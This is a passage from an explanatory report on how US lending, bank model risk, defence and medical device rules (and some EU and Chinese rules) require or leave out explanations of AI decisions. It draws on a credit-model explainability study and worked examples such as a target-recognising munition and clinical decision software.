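In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that a lender may not use an algorithm too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) notes that the CFPB also reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of software that explains a model by approximating it, but did not specify how. The sample forms attached to Regulation B list common reasons for refusal. Under Circular 2023-03, a lender could not tick the closest reason on the form if its real reason was something else.

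The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), contains no criticism of either circular. The agency said its policy was to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but said that while its review continues it would not prioritise enforcement against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance.

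The duty to give accurate reasons did not depend on the circulars. The National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), points out that the statutes, regulations and official commentary remained in place, and that lawyers can still use the circulars' reasoning in court. A lender that cannot work out why its model refused someone still cannot write a lawful notice. But the CFPB no longer officially tells lenders to check the software that produces their reasons.

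Enforcement has probably changed more than the law. The CFPB announced that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require, and noted that other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers. State attorneys general can bring cases under federal consumer finance law, but the CFPB withdrew its 2022 interpretation of those state powers in the same notice and formally rescinded it three days later. Refused applicants can also sue, but a person who is told only "income, debt, length of residence" has little reason to suspect that these reasons are false.

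### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, effective 21 July. The CFPB's official summary, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lists changes on disparate impact, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It doesn't mention adverse action notices, and the commentary on reasons is still in place.

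The change on disparate impact nevertheless affects what an applicant can do with a reason. A lending practice has a disparate impact if it seems neutral but disproportionately harms people of a particular race, sex or other protected group. Such a practice was unlawful unless the lender had a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate impact claims. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the CFPB adopted the change after receiving about 64,500 comments on the proposed rule, most of them opposed. Another firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, cautions that courts may disagree with the CFPB.

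Suppose the example lender's rule on time at an address lowers the scores of recent immigrants more than other people's. A refused immigrant who saw "length of residence" on the notice could previously have argued that this factor unjustifiably harmed people of a particular national origin. On the CFPB's reading, the applicant would instead have to show that the lender treated people differently because of national origin. The reason on the notice would still be true, but it would be less useful as evidence. Mortgage applicants are better protected, because the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

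Lenders also have less reason to ask what lowers a whole group's scores, which requires a different explanation from the one an individual receives. Blattner and Spiess found that some software could identify inputs that accounted for a significant part of the racial gap in a model's predictions. But dropping a few of those inputs did little to close the gap and made the predictions considerably worse. Automated methods that searched for fairer models from the start did better.

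### Testing the software that finds the reasons

Lenders usually turn a model's prediction into a notice in two steps. They first identify the inputs that most raised the applicant's predicted risk, then translate them into phrases called reason codes. For example, three inputs that record mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late might all become "mortgage delinquency". Many lenders take their phrases from the sample forms, which are easy to understand and reveal little to competitors.

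Blattner and Spiess tested the first step in a study with FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation whose funders for the project included JPMorgan Chase. They used national credit bureau records on just over 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012. They trained models on half of these records to predict serious payment problems over the following two years. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs each. A larger neural network and an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, used 652.

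The researchers counted anyone with a predicted default risk above 10% as refused, and sampled 3,000 applicants whom the XGBoost model would refuse. Five companies then used their software to name four inputs behind each refusal, and the researchers added four open-source tools. All nine tools used SHAP (Shapley values) or LIME (local surrogates).

Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In one, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If the model accepted that person, something other than those inputs must have mattered. In the other, they improved the values of the four inputs and measured how far the predicted risk fell. The results for the two models with 652 inputs were as follows.

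| How the four inputs were chosen | Similar applicants whom the model accepted | Average change in predicted risk after the improvement | Refused applicants who then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | −4 percentage points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 percentage point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 | 2% |

LIME was barely better than chance on complex models. It did much better on the logistic regression, where it produced larger falls in predicted risk than SHAP.

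The way inputs were ranked also made a large difference. Two of the nine versions used SHAP but ranked inputs by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, so an input that had helped the applicant could appear among the reasons for refusal. With the worse of these versions, the model accepted 24% of the similar applicants. A lender could truthfully tell a supervisor that it used SHAP and still send applicants poor reasons.

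Software could pass the test with similar applicants by naming an input that is only correlated with the real cause, so the researchers also improved the inputs most closely correlated with the named ones. For all the SHAP versions that looked only for increases in risk, improving the named inputs lowered the predicted risk more than improving the correlated ones did. For LIME, this was true only a little over half the time.

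Even with the best software, only 15% of refused applicants passed after the researchers improved the four inputs given as reasons. Some had been far from passing, and the researchers kept every change within the range of the data. But each input also carries little weight in a model with 652 inputs, so four accurate reasons can account for only a small part of a refusal.

The best versions of the software also didn't always find the same reasons. For the complex models, any two of these versions agreed on 1.8 of four inputs on average, compared with 2.4 for the logistic regression. Sorting the inputs into 14 broader categories, such as "credit limit", raised agreement on the complex models to about 2.3. Two careful lenders with the same model could therefore send the same applicant partly different reasons. Regulation B allows this because it doesn't prescribe one method.

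The companies also had to suggest how each applicant could get approved within a year, which US law doesn't require.

| Model | Average number of changes suggested | Applicants who would then pass |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 44 inputs | 8 | 80% |
| XGBoost, 652 inputs | 62 | 36% |
| Large neural network, 652 inputs | 137 | 27% |

One company found changes that would let 98% of applicants pass the XGBoost model, but they averaged 235 per person. Many of the suggestions were also unrealistic. For the large neural network, 43% of the proposed changes were bigger than any seen in a year of real data.

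For more than a third of applicants assessed by the complex models, the suggested changes included none of the four inputs that the same company had named as reasons. The reasons for a refusal can therefore be entirely different from what the applicant should do next. This is also a problem for the counterfactual explanations that the Court of Justice suggested in Dun & Bradstreet. One realistic change is enough to change the decision under the example lender's formula, but for a model with hundreds of inputs, there may be no short list of realistic changes that would do so.

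The study didn't test the second step, translating inputs into reason codes, because the credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs. An accurate list of inputs could still become a misleading notice if the lender chose the wrong phrases. The study's models were also less refined than the ones lenders use.

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting Policy Findings* (2023), which summarizes the project's policy work, suggests that regulators could specify what makes an explanation technique good enough and whether lenders may use particular techniques to write notices. The CFPB has since withdrawn its two circulars on the subject.

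### What the bank's reviewers must understand

An adverse action notice concerns one refusal. Banks also have to manage model risk, the danger that they will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. From 2011 to 2026, the main US guidance on this was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. It asked for

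- conceptual soundness, meaning that the model's design and assumptions suit its purpose,
- ongoing monitoring, to check that the model still works as conditions change,
- outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what actually happened, and
- effective challenge, meaning critical review by people who understand the model, did not build it, and have enough influence to get it changed.

A bank can analyse outcomes without understanding the model. If the example lender expected 6% of borrowers with scores from 600 to 620 to default, and 11% did, the scores are too generous whatever the cause. Conceptual soundness is harder to judge without that understanding. A reviewer who has the formula can ask why time at an address should count at all and whether half a point a month is the right weight, but nobody can question the weights of a large neural network one by one.

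Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find that most guidance on model risk implies a need for explainability without mentioning it. SR 11-7, for instance, expected staff who use a model to be able to question its assumptions when the results don't seem to make sense. Because banks often cannot see inside models from outside suppliers, it let them rely more on changing the inputs to see how the output responds, and on comparing the model with others. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter, and treats a supplier's model as unfit for use if the bank does not fully understand it.

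The OCC's 2021 handbook for its examiners defined explainability as the extent to which bank staff reasonably understand an AI system's decision-making and results. If a model's conceptual soundness was difficult to evaluate, someone had to decide whether the model was explainable enough for its particular use. The handbook did not set one level of explainability for every model, so a bank could accept less explainability in a model that sorts emails than in one that approves loans.

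### The 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance. It is known as SR 26-2, after the Federal Reserve letter that announced it, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies wanted banks to adapt their practices to their size, complexity and use of models. According to the OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance still covers conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring.

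The bulletin does not mention explainability. It rescinds the OCC's 2021 handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. Blattner and Spiess cite the 1997 bulletin for the practice of ensuring that every relationship in a lending model has an intuitive and defensible link to default risk. Banks can continue these practices, but they no longer have those two texts to follow.

The new guidance is also weaker in other ways. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also matter to smaller banks that use many models or complex ones. It is not enforceable, and the bulletin says non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism".

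The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple arithmetic, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If the example lender were a large bank, whether the guidance applied would depend on the system it used.

| The lender's system | Does the 2026 guidance cover it? | Does the lender owe a refused applicant reasons? |
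|---|---|---|
| A formula whose weights staff chose by hand | Possibly not | Yes |
| The same formula, fitted to past loans | Probably | Yes |
| An ensemble of decision trees | Yes | Yes |
| A language model that reads letters of application | No | Yes |

The guidance does not cover the language model, which is the hardest of these systems to explain. But Regulation B has no exception for generative AI, so the bank would still have to give specific and accurate reasons for each refusal.

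The software that finds those reasons might also count as a model. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, a definition that arguably covers SHAP. The bank's reviewers would then have grounds to validate the software as well as the lending model, perhaps with tests like those of Blattner and Spiess. Their validation would partly replace the check that the CFPB called for in its 2022 circular, but only at banks that choose to follow the guidance.

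In April the agencies also said they planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### A proposal to accept less explainable models

Guidance on model risk usually demands the closest scrutiny of the riskiest models, and a model that nobody can explain counts as riskier. If supervisors insist on explainability, banks must therefore give the fullest explanations for the models that are hardest to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, propose a way for supervisors to relax the requirement.

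A bank would first have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, by comparing their performance in a variety of scenarios. If the complex model were "unambiguously and significantly better", the supervisor could allow it even though it did not fully meet the usual standard of explainability. The shortfall in explainability would have to be limited, and the bank would need safeguards such as

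- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results,
- continuous monitoring of its outputs,
- stronger human oversight and controls on data, and
- circuit breakers that stop the model automatically in extreme situations.

If a failure could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would also have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. A bank benefits if such a model underestimates its risks, because the bank can then hold less capital. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or setting a stricter minimum capital requirement that applies whatever the model calculates.

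The case for this approach depends on how much better complex models are. In Blattner and Spiess's data, the XGBoost model ranked a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter in about 87% of pairs, compared with 82% for the logistic regression. That could prevent many bad loans at a large bank. But the XGBoost model also had 652 inputs, while the logistic regression had 44, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the XGBoost model's complexity. The proposal sets no threshold for "significantly better", and a supervisor could reasonably decide either way.

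The safeguards are also better at detecting erratic models than consistently wrong ones. Like the monitoring in China's financial standard, they could miss a model that had refused people for a bad reason from the start. To find that reason, a human reviewer would need to understand something about how the model reaches its decisions.

A US bank with a supervisor's waiver could use the less explainable model to estimate its losses or detect fraud. If it used the model to refuse loans, it would still have to give each rejected applicant accurate reasons under Regulation B, because the waiver would not change the bank's duties to its customers.

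## US defence policy: traceable systems and operators who understand them

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, requires people inside the department to understand how a system works, test it under realistic conditions and be able to switch it off. Its policies don't require a weapon to produce reasons for each decision, and they don't entitle anyone outside the department to an explanation, including people whom a weapon harms by mistake.

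### The 2020 principles

The Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable in both combat and non-combat uses.

The "traceable" principle comes closest to a duty to explain. The department must develop and use AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". It must also have auditable methods, data sources and documentation. This goes beyond traceability in the usual sense, because someone has to understand the records as well as keep them. But like the EU AI Act's rules on technical documentation, the principle doesn't clearly require anyone to know why a system produced a particular output. It also doesn't define "relevant" or "appropriate".

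The "governable" principle requires the department to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". People can deactivate a system without an explanation of its behaviour, but someone has to notice the behaviour in time.

In November 2023 the department's Chief Digital and AI Office published a Responsible AI Toolkit to help project teams apply the principles. The voluntary toolkit guides teams through an assessment that includes keeping logs for traceability and monitoring the system after release.

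### What Directive 3000.09 requires people to understand

The Department of Defense's rules for weapons are in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

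Suppose the army buys a munition that circles over an area, uses a neural network to find rocket launchers and dives on them. During training, the network learned to recognise a launcher mainly by the long rack on the back of a truck, but a civilian truck carrying pipes looks much the same from above.

| Who has to understand | What they have to understand |
|---|---|
| "Relevant personnel" | The weapon's technologies and data sources |
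| Trained operators | What they must do, what the system will do, its current status, and how to turn its functions on and off |
| Operators and commanders | How the weapon's autonomy works, and its capabilities and limits under realistic conditions |

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* requires technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that this clause was new and connects it to deep learning, which is often hard to explain. The requirements for interfaces were similar in the earlier version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012).

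The clause covers technologies and data sources, not individual decisions. An engineer could explain that the munition uses a neural network trained on pictures of trucks and launchers, and show an auditor every picture. That might satisfy the clause even if nobody knew that the network relies on the rack.

US defence policy requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators". A munition's screen might display "searching", then "launcher found", then "attacking in 20 seconds", beside a button that cancels the attack. A trained operator would understand these messages but could not tell from them whether the system had misidentified a load of pipes as a launcher. A live picture of the target would probably be more useful than a list of reasons, but the enemy may be jamming the connection.

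### Testing and senior review

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through realistic tests, including against adversaries who adapt to it. The tests must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request operator input. Engineers must also be able to reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Any change after the initial operational tests requires appropriate new testing.

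The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but doesn't give a number for what is acceptable. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive also lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The directive leaves those to guidance from other offices.

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The example munition would need this approval. Weapons that only defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks usually don't need it, provided an operator supervises them and they target only objects. Before a weapon enters use, the officials verify its test results, legal review, training and interface, and its consistency with the AI principles. They don't have to verify the "explainable by" clause separately,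 so they consider explainability mainly under the "traceable" principle.

The public knows little about how this review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 statement that no weapon had yet required the review. DefenseScoop (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Emerging Technology Observatory summarises a legislative provision that would require the department to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain why it was granted.

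The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything else that isn't a weapon system. Software that recommends targets to an officer might therefore fall outside it, even if the officer accepts nearly every recommendation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

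The department has also paid for research on explaining individual decisions. From 2017 to 2021 its research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called Explainable AI, or XAI. It aimed to make machine-learning models more explainable without much loss of accuracy, so that users could understand them, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively. Some teams worked on tools for analysts who sift through images and other data, and others on autonomous systems whose operators must decide when to rely on them. A separate group studied the psychology of explanation.

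The teams tested their explanations on thousands of people, often by comparing users who saw an explanation with users who saw only the system's answer. In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's organisers, Gunning, Vorm, Wang and colleagues, reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations, but that explanations didn't always improve users' performance. Explanations helped only if the task was hard enough and they weren't a burden to follow. They were most useful in unusual cases and when the AI was wrong. The organisers found no single technique that suited every user and task.

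Later experiments give more reason for caution. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct. But Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people solving mazes with an AI accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference.

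This suggests that an explanation is useful to the munition's operator if it helps them spot a mistake quickly. A picture with the rack highlighted might prompt the operator to look again and see pipes, while "launcher, 94% confidence" would give them nothing to check. But most of these experiments involved no combat, so they don't show how an operator with 20 seconds would react. Research on clinicians has raised similar concerns that people rely too much on advice that comes with an explanation.

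### What changed in 2026

The Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy on 9 January that puts speed first. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy doesn't define alignment or mention explainability, and the word "interpretable" appears only in the description of a project on deterrence.

Defense One (2026) interpreted the strategy as treating responsible AI and ethics as "blockers" to remove. The memo's list of blockers includes neither, but it does include "test and evaluation and certification". A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. It could arguably waive parts of the AI principles and Directive 3000.09, because both are department policy. Under the directive, however, only the Deputy Secretary can waive its senior review.

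The memo's section on "Responsible AI" rejects models with ideological "tuning" and models whose usage policies limit lawful military applications. It doesn't repeal the 2020 principles or mention the toolkit, but it requires the Chief Digital and AI Office to align all existing AI guidance with the memo, so the toolkit's status is uncertain.

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and required annual reviews after that. National security agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

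| Term | Definition in the memorandum, in brief |
|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions |
| Robust | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use |
| Steerable | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives |
| Controllable | People can monitor its operation and results, and correct it |

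Explainability is not on the list. Steerability is the most demanding of the four, because a developer who shapes a model's internal behaviour needs a way to find out which objectives it actually pursues. The memorandum doesn't require developers to demonstrate this by examining the model's internals, so they would presumably test its behaviour instead.

Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later, worried that a quick revision could shorten testing or limit human judgement. The deadline was 3 September. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from that week, still treated the update as pending. It is unclear whether the department has since issued the update, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

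Congress may put some of the requirements into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would codify the directive's review process. It would also require weapons to record "target selection data and logic", and create a central repository of failures, near misses and unintended behaviour. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive requirements set by statute. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its own version of the bill by mid-October. The Senate's version had passed only in committee.

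As with the logs that the EU AI Act requires, the munition's record of its "logic" might contain little more than a score and the threshold for attack. To discover that the rack had produced the score, an investigator would also need the image and the exact version of the network.

### Contracts, auditors and the test office

The 2026 documents also change what the department must ask of its suppliers. Under the January strategy, contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use". Suppliers must document the interfaces between components well enough for another company to connect its own software, but they needn't document how a model was trained or why it produces particular outputs. NSPM-11 also requires that no company be able to disable or materially modify an AI system that a mission depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement would help an auditor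 establish which version was running when something went wrong.

The strategy also calls for the military to have access to the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. If the department used such a model in a weapon, the directive would require appropriate testing of the change. Thirty days leaves little time for realistic trials, and test results for the previous model might not apply to the new one.

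The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in 2023 that the Department of Defense had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. Without such guidance, each programme has to work out for itself which documents and testing rights to ask a supplier for.

US defence policy relies on testing AI systems rather than on reasons for their decisions, so it depends heavily on having enough people to do the testing. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees realistic trials of major weapons. Hegseth ordered it to cut about half its staff in May 2025, and the Arms Control Association reports that the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee's draft would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected.

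### Whether tested reliability is enough

Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that autonomous weapons, like any other weapon, need proof that they work and a human who is accountable for using them. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's directive on autonomous weapons in 2023. In Horowitz's account, the directive never required a "human in the loop" for each attack. A commander authorises force, and an operator launches the weapon or turns on its automatic mode. The navy has used the Phalanx, a gun that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, since 1980, and its operators don't need an explanation for each shot.

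Critics doubt that authorising a weapon is enough to make someone accountable for what it does. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if an autonomous weapon wrongly kills people, it may be unfair to blame the commander, who could not predict or control its choice. He argued that blaming the programmer is unfair for similar reasons, and that punishing the machine makes no sense. Human Rights Watch calls the 2023 directive an inadequate response to these concerns. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the directive with Human Rights Watch, objects that it doesn't make clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgement is.

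Horowitz could reply that commanders already answer for missiles whose electronics they couldn't explain. But engineers understand those electronics and can usually tell commanders when a missile is likely to fail. With a neural network, even the engineers may not know when it is likely to fail.

How far testing can make up for this depends partly on the number of trials. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below *p*, where

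$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the munition flies over 300 harmless vehicles in trials and attacks none, its error rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, it would wrongly attack about 20 of every 2,000 harmless vehicles it encountered in a war. To bring that upper limit down to 0.1%, it would have to fly over about 3,000 harmless vehicles in trials without attacking any.

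Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If none of the 3,000 vehicles was a lorry carrying pipes, the munition could have a perfect trial record and still attack every such lorry it meets. An enemy who discovered the flaw could fit ordinary lorries with dummy racks to draw fire.

Explanations could improve the tests. If engineers applied feature attribution to the network's image scores and found that the rack mattered most, they would know to add pipe lorries to the trials. Commanders could then learn of this problem as one of the weapon's limits, which the directive already requires them to understand. A commander who sent the munition over a pipe factory after that warning would be much easier to hold responsible than one who had no warning.

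Horowitz accepts that the case for autonomy is weaker on a cluttered battlefield. Ships and aircraft are relatively easy to identify. An autonomous tank would face so many different situations that it would probably need close human oversight and a narrower mission. The example munition has the same problem as the tank, because it has to distinguish military trucks from civilian ones on land.

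## Medical device approval: evidence that it works, and a basis the doctor can review

Medical regulators, like the Pentagon, rely mainly on testing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device on evidence that it is safe and works for its intended use, and it can authorise an AI device even if nobody can explain how the device reaches its results. But explanation helps determine which software the FDA regulates. Some programs that advise doctors are not regulated as devices if the doctor can review the basis of the advice.

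### Authorisation without an explanation

The evidence a manufacturer needs depends on the device's risk and on what is already on the market. High-risk devices usually need clinical trials. Most AI devices take an easier route called 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new kind of lower-risk device can go through De Novo classification.

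In 2018 the FDA used the De Novo process to authorise IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. The clinic receives a recommendation either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen them again in a year. In a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the program correctly identified about 87% of the people with more than mild damage and about 90% of those without it. The clinic therefore knows roughly how often the program is wrong, although it doesn't receive reasons for each recommendation.

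Suppose a hospital buys two other programs. One marks possible pneumonia on chest X-rays. The other reads a patient's medical record and ranks antibiotics for the doctor to consider.

### How software escapes device regulation

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four conditions in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA explains how it interprets them in non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

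| Condition | X-ray program | Antibiotic program |
|---|---|---|
| It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor | Fails | Meets it |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Fails | Meets it |
| It supports a health care professional with recommendations on prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Probably fails, because it gives a specific diagnostic result | Meets it, because it offers a ranked list |
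| It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations and not rely primarily on them | Makes no difference, because the program is already a device | Depends on what the developer discloses |

The X-ray program is a device however well it explains its results. The antibiotic program can avoid FDA review, but only if doctors can review its advice instead. If they can't, the developer may still sell the program as a device once it meets the FDA's requirements, which include showing that it works. A developer that can explain its software may never have to show the FDA any evidence.

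The developer first judges whether its software meets the conditions, although the FDA can later disagree. The exclusion covers only software for healthcare professionals, so a program that recommends antibiotics directly to patients is a device. A patient whose doctor follows the advice of the hospital's program has no right under this section to see the basis for that advice.

### What the doctor has to be told

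The FDA issued final guidance on these conditions in September 2022 and revised it in January 2026. Both versions recommend that the developer tell the doctor

- what the software is for, and for which patients,
- which medical information it needs and why that information is relevant,
- how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and study results, and
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any data that are missing or unexpected.

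The developer should provide this in plain language even if the software is complex or proprietary. The developer may use a different approach if doctors can still review the basis of the software's recommendations.

The FDA's 2022 version was stricter in several ways than the version the FDA (2026) reissued on 29 January.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| How the software reaches its recommendations | A summary of the "logic or methods" | A summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods |
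| Plain-language background | Inputs, logic or methods, datasets and validation | Underlying sources |
| A single recommendation or a risk score | The software is a device | The FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Urgent decisions | Fail the conditions on recommendations and on independent review | Fail the condition on independent review |

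The new wording on logic could make a large difference to a developer that uses a neural network. The developer could describe the antibiotic program as "a machine-learning model trained on 200,000 patient records" and argue that this sufficiently summarizes the program's general approach.

One of the FDA's examples suggests otherwise. It describes software that uses the patient's medical record to recommend follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and discloses a summary of its performance. The FDA still considers the software a device, partly because the doctor can't find out which "key variables" influenced the recommendations. The other reasons are that the developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs or give enough detail about its development and validation data.

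The antibiotic program would therefore probably need something close to a local explanation, such as "ranked first because of the patient's kidney function and penicillin allergy". The developer could produce this with a feature attribution, but the FDA doesn't ask in its guidance for evidence that these variables determined the ranking. It suggests usability testing in some cases, which could show that doctors understand the explanation but not that it is faithful.

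In another example, a program ranks depression treatments by searching a database of clinical studies. It fails because the doctor can't read the full studies or see which ones most closely match the patient. By the same reasoning, a language model that ranked antibiotics would have to identify its sources. Even then, it could cite a suitable guideline that hadn't affected its ranking.

The FDA excludes urgent decisions because of automation bias. A doctor who must act immediately may not have time to consider anything except the software's suggestion. The new enforcement policy can cover software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, but not software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that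 urgency still counts against software under the condition on independent review.

*FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, by the law firm King & Spalding, criticised the 2022 guidance because its condition on recommendations included requirements that are not in the statute. The 2026 revision removed one of them. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner presented the changes as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. It also notes that the agency didn't seek public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

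### Transparency for AI devices

For AI that does count as a device, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published non-binding guiding principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, in June 2024. The principles define transparency as how clearly appropriate information about a device is communicated to the relevant people. This information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The regulators therefore accept that the logic may be unavailable.

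Under these principles, the maker of the X-ray program should tell the hospital how well the program performs, for which patients, and where the evidence has gaps. It should also consider when users need each piece of information. For example, a warning that the program performs poorly on children is more useful beside a child's X-ray than in the manual.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices is more detailed. The FDA intends it to cover both the documents manufacturers submit and how they manage a device throughout its life. DLA Piper's *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions draft guidance* (2025) lists transparency, bias, data quality and human factors among the guidance's main concerns. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA releases draft guidance on AI enabled medical devices*, the guidance encourages clear labelling that explains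 what the AI does, its limitations and how to use it. Such labelling is closer to the EU AI Act's instructions for deployers than to reasons for a particular result. The guidance still appears to be a draft, and a final version would also consist of recommendations.

### The EU and China

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) likewise concerns safety and performance. The manufacturer must support its claims with a clinical evaluation, and software must give repeatable and reliable results. If software provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions, an independent organisation called a notified body must normally assess it before it goes on the market. The regulation doesn't specifically require AI to be explainable.

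EU medical device law also has no equivalent of the US exclusion for software that lets a doctor review the basis for its recommendations. The hospital's antibiotic program would therefore be a device in the EU even if it explained every ranking perfectly. The AI Act's requirements on instructions and human oversight are due to apply to such products from August 2028.

China's device regulator published a review guideline for AI medical devices, *人工智能医疗器械注册审查指导原则*, in March 2022. It distinguishes white-box algorithms, which people can interpret well, from black-box algorithms, which are difficult to relate to existing medical knowledge. Manufacturers can register either kind. They submit a report on the algorithm's risks, data quality, training and testing. They also analyse which factors affect its performance. For the X-ray program, these might include the make of scanner and the severity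 of the disease.

Under the Chinese guideline, the instructions for decision-support software should also summarise its training, performance and clinical evaluation. But unlike China's financial standard, the guideline doesn't require a certain number of explanation methods, so a manufacturer can register a tumour-detecting neural network without using any particular explanation method.

### How much manufacturers disclose

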